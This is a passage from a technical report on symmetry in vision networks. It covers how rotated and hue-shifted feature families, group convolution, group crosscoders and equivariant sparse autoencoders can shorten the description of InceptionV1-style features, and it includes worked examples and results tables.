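Rotating the kernel by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the other three. At the left boundary of a green disc on a purple background, green lies to the right, so the detector of green on the right fires and contributes 1. The other three detectors each contribute 1 at their own boundaries, for a total of 4. A purple disc on a green background gives −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. A straight vertical boundary through the centre gives 0, because the detector of green on the right fires only in the middle column, where its weights are zero.

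A neuron for a purple centre needs no new kernel. If we shift every hue by 180 degrees, the green centre becomes purple, and the detector for green on the right becomes a detector for purple on the right, which is the same as the existing detector for green on the left. By the weight rule, the kernel from the green-on-the-left detector to the purple-centre neuron is the one shown above. Two centre-surround neurons with four inputs each use eight kernels, and we can derive all eight from one kernel using the hue and rotation symmetries.

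Line and curve detectors excite rotation-invariant neurons in a similar way. Some early line-like detectors excite a small-circle neuron where their lines run around its centre, and a diverging-lines neuron where their lines point away from its centre. The two circuits use the same inputs and differ only in the angle between each line and the direction from the centre to that line.

When both families transform, the relation between the two neurons determines the weight. Hue makes the simplest example because a hue shift doesn't move anything in the image. Olah and colleagues show two layers of colour centre-surround neurons in which each later neuron receives excitation from the same hue, inhibition from slightly different hues and almost nothing from very different ones. Suppose that there are six hues, 60 degrees apart, and that a colour at 0 degrees gives

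(1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5).

Let each later neuron have a weight of 1 from its own hue and −0.4 from its two neighbours. The neuron at 0 degrees then receives 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its neighbours receive 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The others receive zero or less, so after the ReLU the result is

(0.6, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1).

The neighbours' responses have dropped from a half to a sixth of the peak. The 36 weights in this example take only three values, 1, −0.4 and 0. The real pattern also changes with depth. In earlier layers, very different hues inhibit each other, but once the network has separated those, the inhibition is mostly between similar hues. Olah and colleagues chose these neurons because their circuit was straightforward. Other neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and may have more complex weights.

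A circuit can also fall into different categories for different transformations. Colour-contrast detectors of every hue excite a horizontal line detector if the colour changes across the line, and inhibit it if the colour changes along the line. This circuit is equivariant→equivariant for rotation, because a vertical line detector uses the same weights rotated by a quarter turn. It is equivariant→invariant for hue, because the line detector's response doesn't depend on which colours are involved.

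### Ten angles feeding ten angles

Suppose ten early curve detectors feed ten late ones, and the detectors in each set are spaced 36 degrees apart and numbered from 0 to 9. One kernel connects each early detector to each late one, so there are 100 kernels, which have 2,500 weights if each kernel is a 5×5 grid.

By the weight rule, we can turn any pair back until the early detector is number 0. The kernel from early detector 3 to late detector 5, for example, is the kernel from 0 to 2 turned by 3 × 36 = 108 degrees. So we only need the ten kernels that lead from early detector 0. If we number them by the late detector they reach, the whole table is

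```
0 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1
1 0 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2
2 1 0 9 8 7 6 5 4 3
3 2 1 0 9 8 7 6 5 4
4 3 2 1 0 9 8 7 6 5
5 4 3 2 1 0 9 8 7 6
6 5 4 3 2 1 0 9 8 7
7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 9 8
8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 9
9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0
```

with a column for each early detector and a row for each late one. Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, and the number that drops off the end returns at the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. It gives only the choice of kernel, and each kernel in a column still has to turn by that column's angle. Ten kernels with 25 weights each make 250 numbers, a tenth of the original 2,500.

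Reflections could shorten the description further. An arc is its own mirror image, so if the network treats mirror images alike, kernels 1 and 9 are mirror images of each other, as are 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6. Kernels 0 and 5 must each be symmetric, which leaves each with 15 free weights out of 25. The total would then be 4 × 25 + 2 × 15 = 130 numbers.

The pixel grid prevents an exact match at most angles. A quarter turn moves every point of a square grid onto another grid point, but a turn of 36 degrees moves the point (1, 0) to about (0.81, 0.59), where there is no weight. Of the ten rotations, only those by 0 and 180 degrees fit the grid. For the others, we have to interpolate, estimating values between grid points from the values around them. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, averages the values at the four nearest grid points, counting closer points more heavily.

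For example, if a kernel with a weight of 1 at (1, 0) and zeros elsewhere is rotated by 36 degrees, bilinear interpolation spreads the weight over three points, with values of 0.47 at (1, 1), 0.33 at (1, 0) and 0.11 at (0, 1). The rotated kernel is blurrier, and its weights no longer sum to 1. The error is smaller for smooth kernels, but even in the ideal case the reduction from 100 kernels to ten is only approximate for curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart. The four curve detectors that Olah and colleagues use to show the weight pattern avoid this problem because they are 90 degrees apart.

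### Networks with the rule built in

A designer can also impose the weight rule from the start. Cohen and Welling do this with group convolution. An ordinary filter slides across positions, while theirs also passes through every rotation in the group. An earlier neuron then has a pose h, which combines its position and its angle, and a later neuron has a pose g. Leaving out the sum over families, the later neuron receives

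Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h),

where f(h) is the earlier activity, ψ is the stored filter and g⁻¹ undoes g. The weight depends only on g⁻¹h, the earlier pose as it appears from the later one. If a transformation T changes both poses, the T's cancel, since (Tg)⁻¹(Th) = g⁻¹h. This is the rule W(a→b) = W(Ta→Tb) once more.

*Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) discusses a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a neural network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure. The theorem covers exact equivariance, so it doesn't establish how close an approximately equivariant network must come to this structure.

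Group convolution helps avoid mistakes about which weights should match. Olah and colleagues recall that in 2012 one of them often saw researchers make such mistakes on whiteboards while trying to work out how rotated and translated features should interact. Because both the angles and the positions turn, it is easy to forget one.

Cohen and Welling's networks use quarter turns, which rearrange the weights without interpolation. For each pair of families, such a network stores four kernels and expands them into sixteen. In one experiment, they replaced layers of 20 ordinary neurons with layers of ten families, each with four rotated members. Between two such layers, the network stores 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 kernels, as many as between two of the original layers, but each layer has 40 neurons instead of 20.

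On a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 5.03 percent for an ordinary network to 2.28 percent for one with families of rotated filters. Another version kept only the strongest response over the four rotations after every layer, which made each layer invariant. Its error was 3.21 percent, so using rotated copies helped, and keeping their angles for later layers lowered the error further. This fits the equivariant→equivariant circuits of InceptionV1, where late curve detectors depend on the angles of the early ones.

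The digits suit the method because their angles are random. CIFAR-10 is a harder test, since most objects in its photographs are upright. One architecture's error on it fell from 9.44 percent to 8.84 percent with quarter turns, and to 7.59 percent with quarter turns and reflections, without any more weights. Small parts of upright objects still occur at many angles, which may be why the rotations help.

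Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, apply the same construction to hue. They treat a colour as a point with red, green and blue coordinates, so a hue shift is a rotation around the line of greys, where the three coordinates are equal. A shift of 120 degrees turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. It only reorders the three channels, so it is as exact as a quarter turn of the pixel grid. Other shifts can produce colours outside the range a pixel can have. For example, a shift of 180 degrees turns pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), into (0.33, 0.33, 1.33), which has too much blue. The researchers move such colours back into range, which makes the equivariance approximate, but they report that this has little effect in practice.

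Their main demonstration uses digits in three colours, and the network has to identify both the digit and the colour. Some of the 30 combinations are much rarer than others in the 1,514 training images. An ordinary network reached an average accuracy of 71.6 percent, and a network that shared its filters across three hues reached 91.4 percent with about the same number of weights. The gain was largest for rare combinations, because the network could learn the shape of a digit from examples in the other colours. The researchers designed the task so that sharing would help, which makes the size of the gain weak evidence for how much sharing would help with ordinary photographs.

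### One Gabor for a whole dictionary

Sparse coding gives a direct measurement of how much one template can shorten the description. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images (or, One Gabor to Rule them All)*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) noticed that most of the patterns sparse coding learns are the same edge at different positions, sizes and angles. They therefore learned only one pattern and transformed it to produce the rest of the dictionary.

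Five numbers specify each copy: two for scaling it vertically and horizontally, one for rotating it and two for shifting it. The researchers drew these numbers at random from fixed ranges. For each pixel in a copy, they undid the transformation to find the matching point in the template, then interpolated the template's value there. They worked backward from the copy because moving the template's pixels forward would leave them unevenly spaced. Training used every copy's error to adjust the single template, which became a Gabor-like edge.

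They compared dictionaries of 500 to 4,000 patterns, learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on other CIFAR-10 images. Across a range of sizes, the single template needed about half as many active patterns as conventional sparse coding to reconstruct an image with the same error. It also trained faster, taking about ten minutes instead of a few hours for a dictionary of 500. A hundred images were more than enough to learn the template, because every edge in every image provides evidence about it.

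The comparison is somewhat biased toward the single template, because five thousand images were too few for the conventional dictionaries. One with 2,000 patterns contained many copies of whole training images. With more data, the conventional method would probably partly catch up. So the result is strong evidence that sharing a template makes learning more efficient, but weaker evidence that one Gabor is the best dictionary when data are plentiful.

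A conventional dictionary of 500 patterns with 1,024 pixels each contains 512,000 numbers. One template of the same size and 500 transformations, each described by five numbers, take 1,024 + 2,500 = 3,524 numbers, which is about 145 times shorter. Most of these numbers describe the transformations. A regular group would shorten that list too, since ten evenly spaced rotations can be described by the number ten instead of ten separate angles.

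Strictly, these transformations don't form a group. The researchers allowed each dimension to grow by a factor of at most about 1.65, and applying the maximum growth twice gives a factor of about 2.7, which is out of range. Using a single template also doesn't remove the difference between edges and lines. The template can represent a bright line as two nearby edges of opposite sign, but this requires two active patterns, while a separate line template would require one.

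Bergstra and colleagues also had to choose the kinds of transformation in advance. For edges in photographs, shifts, rotations and changes of size are easy to guess. Bergstra and colleagues suggest learning the transformations as well, which would matter most outside images, where the right ones are less obvious.

### What the symmetry leaves to describe

So far we have assumed complete families and exact copies. A missing member adds little to the description. If one of the ten late curve detectors is absent, we delete its row from the circulant table, and the same ten kernels still produce the other 90 entries.

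The uneven spacing in the tuning curves of *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) lengthens the description more. If both the early and the late detectors have irregular angles, the angle between them can be different for all 100 pairs, and the table is no longer circulant. Instead of ten kernels, we would need a formula that gives the kernel for any angle.

Exceptions make the description longer. In the ideal table, 250 numbers replace 2,500. If ten of the 100 kernels don't fit and we list them separately, we need 500 numbers and a note of where the exceptions are, so the description is only about five times shorter instead of ten. Small deviations throughout the table are harder to deal with. Listing them all would cancel the saving, and ignoring them is safe only if the network works about as well without them.

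Some families of features have no symmetry group. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but the small ones are usually in early layers and the large ones in later layers. The weights follow a similar pattern, building small circles from small curves and, in later layers, large circles from large curves. Enlarging the image therefore moves activity into another layer, and the range of sizes ends at the smallest and largest detectors. Olah and colleagues also describe dog-head neurons with different snout lengths, and matching neurons for humans and dogs. Finding such a pair can halve the work of understanding it, but no simple operation on the image changes one member into the other.

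Neurons that belong to no family limit the saving for a whole layer. If half of a layer's 100 neurons belong to families of ten and the rest are unrelated, the list shrinks from 100 items to 55, made up of five templates and 50 single neurons. Olah and colleagues hope that the right architecture could make early vision simpler by another order of magnitude. With families of 16, the size they use in a network with built-in rotations, about 96 percent of the neurons would have to belong to a complete family for the list to become ten times shorter. They say that the vast majority of features in early vision seem to be equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these, but they don't give a percentage. Families that vary in both hue and angle can be larger, so a tenfold reduction might be possible in the earliest layers.

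A curve detector in mixed3b connects to the 256 neurons of mixed3a through a 5×5 window, which gives it 6,400 weights if we multiply its two convolutions together. Ten such detectors have 64,000 weights. Perfect rotational symmetry, in mixed3a as well, would reduce these to the 6,400 of a single detector. To understand those weights, we would still need an account of how the detector joins short edges along a curve. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, even though they soon noticed that its members were rotated copies.

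We also can't infer from the group what the template detects. Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and detectors of dark-to-bright edges all have a full circle of orientations, so they have the same group and the same stabilizer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme example of a layer that outputs 1 for every input, which detects nothing but is equivariant to every rearrangement of its neurons.

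A neuron whose feature visualization shows a curve may not belong to the curve family. Neuron 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles. Adding it to a rotated family because of its shape would have hidden what it does.

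Olah and colleagues compare a family to code that a program repeats in many places. If we notice the repetition, we only have to understand the code once. But finding the repetition in InceptionV1 meant looking through the neurons by hand, which they describe as quite a bit of work.

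## Can families of features be found automatically, even when they have no name?

In 2020 the researchers behind the neuron studies sorted every neuron in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by hand. They used feature visualizations, photographs, and the weights connecting each neuron to the layers before and after it. They wrote separate articles about a few neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. They called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but described others as categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in.

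The researchers soon ran out of everyday words to describe neurons, so for those that respond to curves facing away from the centre, they borrowed "evolute" from geometry and gave it a new meaning. Many neurons in mixed3b have no simple description. Some seem to be a step towards detecting a part of an animal's body, but still respond to many other things.

Automatic labelling doesn't help find unnamed families if the labels come from a fixed list of concepts. Net Dissect is a tool that matches neurons with concepts people have marked in photographs. It classed many apparent curve and boundary detectors in mixed3b as weak detectors of something else, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For example, it matched neuron 372 most closely with cats, although the neuron appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

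We can use symmetry to compare features without naming them. If one feature is a rotated copy of another, we can detect this by rotating images and comparing the two features' responses, whatever the features detect.

### Group crosscoders

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, builds this comparison into the training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from one shared code. Researchers introduced crosscoders to match features across layers or models. In a group crosscoder, the sets of activations come from transformed versions of the same image.

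Gorton runs InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph, made up of 16 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart and 16 mirror-image versions. She records the activations of mixed3b at ten points per photograph, following each point as the image turns. For each point, this gives 32 blocks of 480 numbers, with one number per neuron in each block, or 15,360 in total. Most of the points are where the activations are strong, and all are within a circle to avoid edge effects.

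The encoder receives only the block from the untransformed image, x₀, and computes the strength of each feature as in an ordinary SAE:

f(x₀) = ReLU(Wx₀ + b).

The decoder has to reconstruct all 32 blocks from these strengths. Each feature has a decoder vector with one block per transformation, and the loss is the sum of the errors in all the blocks plus the usual sparsity penalty. The task is possible because mixed3b is roughly equivariant. If the original image contains a curve at 0 degrees, the next version contains one at 22.5 degrees, and the decoder can learn which neurons respond to it. One decoder vector contains the layer's response to the feature at every angle, which is the feature's whole orbit.

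A smaller example shows how Gorton finds the families. Take four curve detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and a group of four rotations. Ideal decoder vectors for two of the features would be

| Feature | Block for 0° | Block for 90° | Block for 180° | Block for 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Curve at 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

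Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is 0, because the two rows differ in every block, so an ordinary comparison would treat the features as unrelated. But if we move the last block of the second row to the front, the rows become identical and the similarity rises to 1. Gorton's score for two features i and j is the highest similarity that any such rearrangement can produce:

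S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder vectors and g shifts whole blocks without changing the numbers inside them. For a reflection, g exchanges the 16 ordinary blocks with the 16 mirrored ones and reverses their order around the circle, because an anticlockwise turn looks clockwise in a mirror.

### What the blocks reveal about symmetry

We can also compare the blocks of a single feature with one another. With one neuron for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines, the four blocks for a vertical line are

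(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1).

The block for 180 degrees repeats the block for 0 degrees. In general, if a transformation h is in a feature's stabilizer, applying h before any other transformation makes no difference, so the matching blocks are equal. The pattern of repeated blocks therefore gives the stabilizer.

Gorton draws this as a grid showing how similar each block is to every other, for three features of decreasing curvature. The curves match themselves only after a 360-degree turn. The line also matches itself after a half turn, which is eight steps of 22.5 degrees, so its grid also has two bands parallel to the diagonal, eight blocks away from it.

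Here is what an ideal feature of each kind would give with all 32 transformations:

| Feature | Repeats after | Mirror symmetry | Members of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 360° | no | 32 |
| Arc | 360° | yes | 16 |
| Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other | 360° | yes | 16 |
| S-shape | 180° | no | 16 |
| Line | 180° | yes | 8 |
| Circle | any turn | yes | 1 |

We could fill in such a row for a neuron that nobody has managed to describe. If the neuron repeats after 180 degrees and has no mirror symmetry, we would predict that rotating any image by 180 degrees leaves its response unchanged, and that mirroring the image usually changes it. But the description is coarse, because with 16 rotations a feature can only repeat after 360, 180, 90, 45 or 22.5 degrees. A researcher would still have to work out the template.

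The blocks also reflect the symmetry of the layer's response, which can be greater than the symmetry of the pattern. For example, a dark-to-bright edge repeats only after a full turn, but its blocks would repeat after 180 degrees in a layer of only complex Gabors, which respond the same way to either polarity. Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude, so two blocks can get the maximum score even when one is much weaker than the other.

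### Are the clusters real?

To see whether the scores produce families, Gorton uses UMAP, an algorithm that arranges items so that similar ones tend to lie close together. It arranges the features first in four dimensions and then in two. The plot shows separate clusters that largely match the families from the manual taxonomy. Some clusters are also ordered internally, such as one of divots and corners that runs from angular to curved.

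The same procedure gives a blurrier map when applied to an ordinary SAE trained on all of mixed3b. The map shows order within the curve family, but the boundaries between families are less clear. Gorton concludes that group crosscoders separate the families better.

This comparison changes both the kind of training and the similarity score. The crosscoder map uses a score that ignores rotation and reflection, while the SAE map uses plain cosine similarity, under which a curve at 0 degrees and one at 90 degrees can look unrelated. The sharper clusters may therefore come mostly from the score. Gorton describes a method that could serve as a control. It records how strongly each feature of an ordinary SAE responds to every transformed version of every image, then shifts these lists of responses in the same way as the blocks. The paper gives no results for this method. Gorton prefers crosscoders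 because the lists become very long, whereas a crosscoder does the heavy computation during training.

A two-dimensional UMAP plot is also weak evidence for boundaries between groups. The algorithm preserves neighbours better than distances, and it can leave gaps where the original data have none. Stronger evidence would come from clustering the scores directly and counting how many features land in the same group as in the manual taxonomy. Even then, agreement would be limited evidence, because the manual categories' creators called them ad hoc.

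The grids of block similarities don't have this problem, because the symmetry can be read directly from the numbers. But Gorton shows only three grids, all from one layer and for features on the familiar range from curves to lines. The method still needs to be demonstrated on its most interesting use, which is stating the symmetry of a feature that has no name.

### One matrix for every turn

A group crosscoder uses many weights to represent a family of features. For 16 rotations of mixed3b, each feature has 16 blocks of 480 decoder weights, so a dictionary of 1,000 features needs 1,000 × 16 × 480 = 7.68 million weights. If the dictionary includes a curve at 0 degrees and one at 22.5 degrees, it stores the same blocks twice in a different order.

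Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, store the transformation only once. In their equivariant SAE, an SAE produces a code that should stay the same however the image is turned, and a matrix M applies the transformation to the reconstructed activations. With 1,000 directions of 480 numbers and one 480×480 matrix, the same example would take 710,400 numbers, about one eleventh as many.

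For quarter turns, let ψ(x) be the network's activations on an image x in its chosen starting position, and let gᵖx be the image after p turns. In its original form, training aims for

D(E(ψ(gᵖx))) = ψ(x) and Mᵖψ(x) = ψ(gᵖx),

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The encoder has an extra hidden layer, because Erdogan and Lucic found that a linear one may fail to become invariant. In a layer with four curve detectors, the decoder would return (1, 0, 0, 0) for a curve at any of the four angles, and the ideal matrix would be

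```
0 0 0 1
1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0
```

Multiplying by M once gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and three times gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The trained model is very nearly "one template plus a set of transformations". Training doesn't force M to be a simple shift like this one, or even force four multiplications by M to restore the original vector. M starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and training moves it away only as far as the activations require.

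We can also find stabilizers here. If M leaves a dictionary direction unchanged, the feature is invariant. If M changes the direction but applying M twice restores it, the feature repeats after 180 degrees.

The first equation needs exactly one starting position for each orbit. This is easy to arrange for drawings of shapes but awkward for early vision, because photographs contain curves at every angle. If we treated both a curve at 0 degrees and a curve at 90 degrees as unturned, the activations (0, 1, 0, 0) would have two targets: (1, 0, 0, 0) as a turned copy of the first curve, and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the second curve itself. The SAE could then only learn a compromise between them. The revised paper also tries two objectives that instead train the SAE to produce matching codes, or matching outputs, across the versions of an image.

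Erdogan and Lucic first test their method on a toy model with 8 to 32 known features in 16 dimensions. Equivariant SAEs reconstruct these activations worse than the baselines but recover and detect the true features better. They also use far fewer parameters than the group crosscoders trained for comparison. This favours the matrix, but only in artificial data that follow the assumed symmetry. The full results for the image experiments don't include group crosscoders, so there is no evidence yet that either method works better on the features of a real network.

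In another toy experiment, the starting positions were random. The learned directions still matched the true ones well, with average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.88. Detection from a single SAE feature was less reliable. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 for 8 features and below 0.45 for 32. Crowding therefore remains a problem even when the SAE doesn't have to represent each angle separately.

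### How much does the matrix explain?

The first image experiment used 64×64-pixel drawings with one of eight shapes in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic trained two small networks to compress and restore these drawings, and also used a vision transformer trained on other images. They then tested a network for galaxy images and one for blood cell images. For each network, they measured R², the share of the variance in the turned image's activations that M predicts, and compared it with a baseline that assumes turning the image changes nothing.

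The last column below, calculated from their figures for quarter turns, gives the share of the baseline's error that the matrix removes:

| Images | Network | R² with M | R² of the baseline | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Convolutional | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Shapes | Fully connected | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Shapes | Vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxies | ConvNeXt | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
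| Blood cells | Vision transformer | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

For shapes, the matrix explains over 97 percent of the variance in all three networks, including when the group also contains reflections. For the vision transformer, however, most of the explained variance comes from activations that barely change when the image turns. In the two networks for scientific images, the matrix removes less than half of the remaining error. A linear rule captures the effect of rotation almost completely in the small networks but only partly in the larger ones.

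A layer can have an R² close to 1 without containing rotated families. A quarter turn only reorders the pixels, which is a linear operation, so if a layer just copied the image, a matrix could perfectly predict its response to the turned image. The fit mainly tests whether the layer has kept the information needed for that prediction. The vertical-edge filter from the start of this report, on its own, gives 0 for both a horizontal edge and a blank patch. After a quarter turn, the edge gives 3 and the blank patch still gives 0, so no matrix can predict the new response from the old one.

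Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, states this condition in general: if a layer gives two inputs the same activations, it must still do so after both are transformed. Sun's experiments on hue shifts suggest two checks on a learned matrix. The first is to repeat the measurement on an untrained network. An untrained network scored 0.976 on a measure of orderly hue structure and a trained one scored 0.868, so the images and the architecture accounted for much of that structure. The second is to pass the transformed activations through the rest of the network. Sun found that a random matrix could beat a correctly fitted one on a geometric score while completely destroying the later layers' behaviour.

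### Worse reconstruction, more useful features

Erdogan and Lucic judge the features by how well a simple classifier can use them. For the shapes, they set 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a certain shape, or contains it in a certain orientation. The classifiers work with reconstructions made from a limited number of SAE features. These are some of the F1 scores for quarter turns, averaged over the three networks, with four features active per image:

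| Question | SAE features kept | Ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 1 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Is the shape present? | 16 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Is it in this orientation? | 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Is it in this orientation? | 16 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Some form of equivariant SAE scores best in 79 of the 80 combinations of question type, group and settings. The exception is a question about position, where an ordinary SAE with a larger dictionary scores higher, 0.64 to 0.60.

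Part of the advantage arises because an ordinary SAE can split one shape across several features. If it has a separate feature for each of four orientations, each feature detects only a quarter of the shapes. Without false alarms, that gives an F1 score of 0.4, while a single invariant feature could reach 1. A classifier that uses all four orientation features can also reach 1. The gap for "Is the shape present?" does narrow as the classifier gets more features, but it doesn't close.

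The orientation scores are harder to interpret. An invariant code contains no information about how far the image has turned. The output gets that information from Mᵖ, and someone has to supply p. If the experimenters supplied p for the test images, they gave the equivariant SAE part of the answer, which the ordinary SAE had to encode. This would explain why, with one feature, the equivariant SAE scores about as well on orientation as on whether the shape is present.

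The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this difficulty, because the classifiers use only the codes and the categories don't depend on orientation. GalaxyMNIST has 10,000 images in four classes, and the blood-cell collection has 41,906 images of 18 cell types. The equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate classifiers on both datasets. For galaxies, these classifiers matched ones that used the network's original activations once enough features were available.

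They did this despite reconstructing the activations worse than ordinary SAEs. Among the three equivariant versions for galaxies, the one with the best reconstruction had the worst classification accuracy. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. That seems right for these tasks, because recording the angle of every galaxy improves reconstruction but doesn't help a classifier sort galaxies by type. On the shapes, though, the equivariant SAEs often also reconstructed the two small networks' activations better.

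To explain a network, though, we can't discard what a classifier doesn't need. InceptionV1 uses the angles of its early curve detectors to build later ones, so an SAE that lost them would miss part of the computation even if it did well on rotation-invariant labels. A better test for our purposes is to put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network and measure how the network's output changes. Erdogan and Lucic do this, and the equivariant SAEs tend to do better on the small shape networks but do worse on the vision transformer.

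### Someone still has to choose the group

Both methods find only the symmetries the researcher tests for. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, which isn't a multiple of 22.5, so a group of 16 rotations doesn't include that turn. The closest step, 112.5 degrees, would give a partial match that is easy to mistake for noise. A group of 12 rotations would detect the triangle's symmetry but miss a symmetry of 45 degrees. Rotations and reflections also can't connect colour detectors that differ only in hue. Gorton suggests adding hue or size to the group, but a researcher has to think of each addition.

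Other work tries to learn the group from data. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) also notes that most methods for using symmetry assume we know the group. A common approach is to learn a generator, a rule for a very small transformation that produces the whole group when repeated. For rotation, the generator moves the point (x, y) slightly in the direction (−y, x). LieGAN, an earlier method, trains a generator so that the transformed examples follow the same distribution as the originals.

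Looking for symmetries in a collection of photographs doesn't suit finding families of features well, because most photographs are upright and the collection changes noticeably when we turn every picture on its side. Such a method could reject rotation, even though mixed3b has curve detectors at many angles. Small patches would be a better starting point because their contents vary more in orientation.

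Methods like LieGAN also generally have to start again for every new case. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) instead trains one model to take in a function and return its symmetries, so that what it learns from some functions helps with others. The neurons in a layer are related functions, each from an image to a response, so such a model could in principle return the stabilizer of every neuron, including the unnamed ones, although a function of thousands of pixels would be hard to handle as input. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) looks for symmetries in a network's weights instead. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output the same, but this doesn't show what happens when the image turns.

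To learn the group from the features themselves, we would need a criterion that rules out trivial answers. Requiring only that a matrix can predict the transformation's effect is too weak, because a layer that copied the pixels would meet this criterion for every linear change to the image. It might be enough to require that the transformation map most dictionary features onto other dictionary features, as a rotation does with curve detectors. Another option is to look only for features that belong together, without learning the group. *Structuring Sparsity* does this when it collects the curve detectors into one block without any list of rotations. The researcher must then discover that moving through the block corresponds to rotating a curve.

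## Is a rotated family many detectors or one continuous feature?

So far we have counted the curve detectors as ten features, or somewhat more if we include the SAE features that fill the gaps between them. But curves in photographs can have any angle, and multiples of 36 degrees aren't special. We could instead count the whole family as one feature with angle as a continuous coordinate. The activations for all angles then form a closed loop, and each detector responds along one stretch of it.

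### The loop and its harmonics

Take ten detectors 36 degrees apart, each with the tuning curve

r(θ) = 1 + cos θ + 0.5 cos 2θ,

where θ is the angle between the curve in the image and the detector's preferred angle. A curve at 0 degrees gives the responses

(2.5, 1.96, 0.90, 0.29, 0.35, 0.5, 0.35, 0.29, 0.90, 1.96).

These ten numbers are the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space. If we turn the curve slowly, the point moves smoothly, and after 36 degrees the ten numbers have each moved one place along the list. After 360 degrees, the point is back where it started, so it has traced a closed loop.

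To find the loop's shape, let θ now be the angle of the curve itself and θₖ the preferred angle of detector k. The cosine term in that detector's response is

cos(θ − θₖ) = cos θ cos θₖ + sin θ sin θₖ.

Over all ten detectors, this term contributes cos θ times one fixed list of numbers, the cosines of the preferred angles, plus sin θ times another, their sines. Because the detectors are evenly spaced, the two lists are perpendicular and both have length √5, so this contribution goes around a circle of radius √5 once per turn. The contribution from the 0.5 cos 2θ term goes around a circle of half that radius twice per turn, in a plane perpendicular to the first. These two circular motions are the loop's first and second harmonics.

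The variance of a harmonic is the square of its radius. This variance is 5 for the first harmonic and 1.25 for the second, so the first has 80 percent of the variance and the second has 20 percent. A half turn of the curve moves the first harmonic to the opposite side of its circle but brings the second back to its starting point.

The same steps work for any symmetric tuning curve a₀ + a₁ cos θ + a₂ cos 2θ + …. The share of harmonic m is aₘ² divided by the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding a₀. Narrow tuning curves need more harmonics than broad ones. Uneven spacing turns the circles into ellipses and can tilt their planes towards each other, but it doesn't change the shares, because each detector contributes the same amount to each harmonic wherever its peak is.

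Much of this holds without a rotated family. If a layer's response changes continuously with the angle of the stimulus, it returns to its starting point after a full turn and traces a closed loop. We can split any such loop into harmonics, and harmonic m winds m times by construction. Finding a loop with whole-number windings is therefore no evidence about how a network represents curves. How the variance is divided among the harmonics can be informative, because it depends on the tuning curves.

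### Steerable filters

Engineers use the same mathematics to avoid storing a filter for every angle. A filter is steerable if a fixed, finite set of basis filters can produce all its rotated versions as weighted sums. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) credits the classical formulation to Freeman and Adelson. The simplest case is the first derivative of a Gaussian, for which *A Panorama on Multiscale Geometric Representations, Intertwining Spatial, Directional and Frequency Selectivity* (2011) gives the formula

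G(θ) = cos θ · G(0°) + sin θ · G(90°).

Because convolution is linear, we can also combine the two filters' outputs instead of the filters. This works for the 3×3 edge filter from the start of this report on a patch that brightens steadily in one direction. When the patch brightened at 30 degrees, the "right" and "up" detectors gave 5.2 and 3. A detector at 30 degrees would give 5.2 cos 30° + 3 sin 30° = 6, the full response, although the set has no such filter.

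Sharper filters need a larger basis. According to *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (2020), a derivative of order k needs k + 1 basis filters, so a line filter made from the second derivative needs three. *Principled Design and Implementation of Steerable Detectors* (2018) gives the general condition that a filter is steerable if and only if it has finitely many angular harmonics. Steerable filters can still approximate any other filter as closely as we like.

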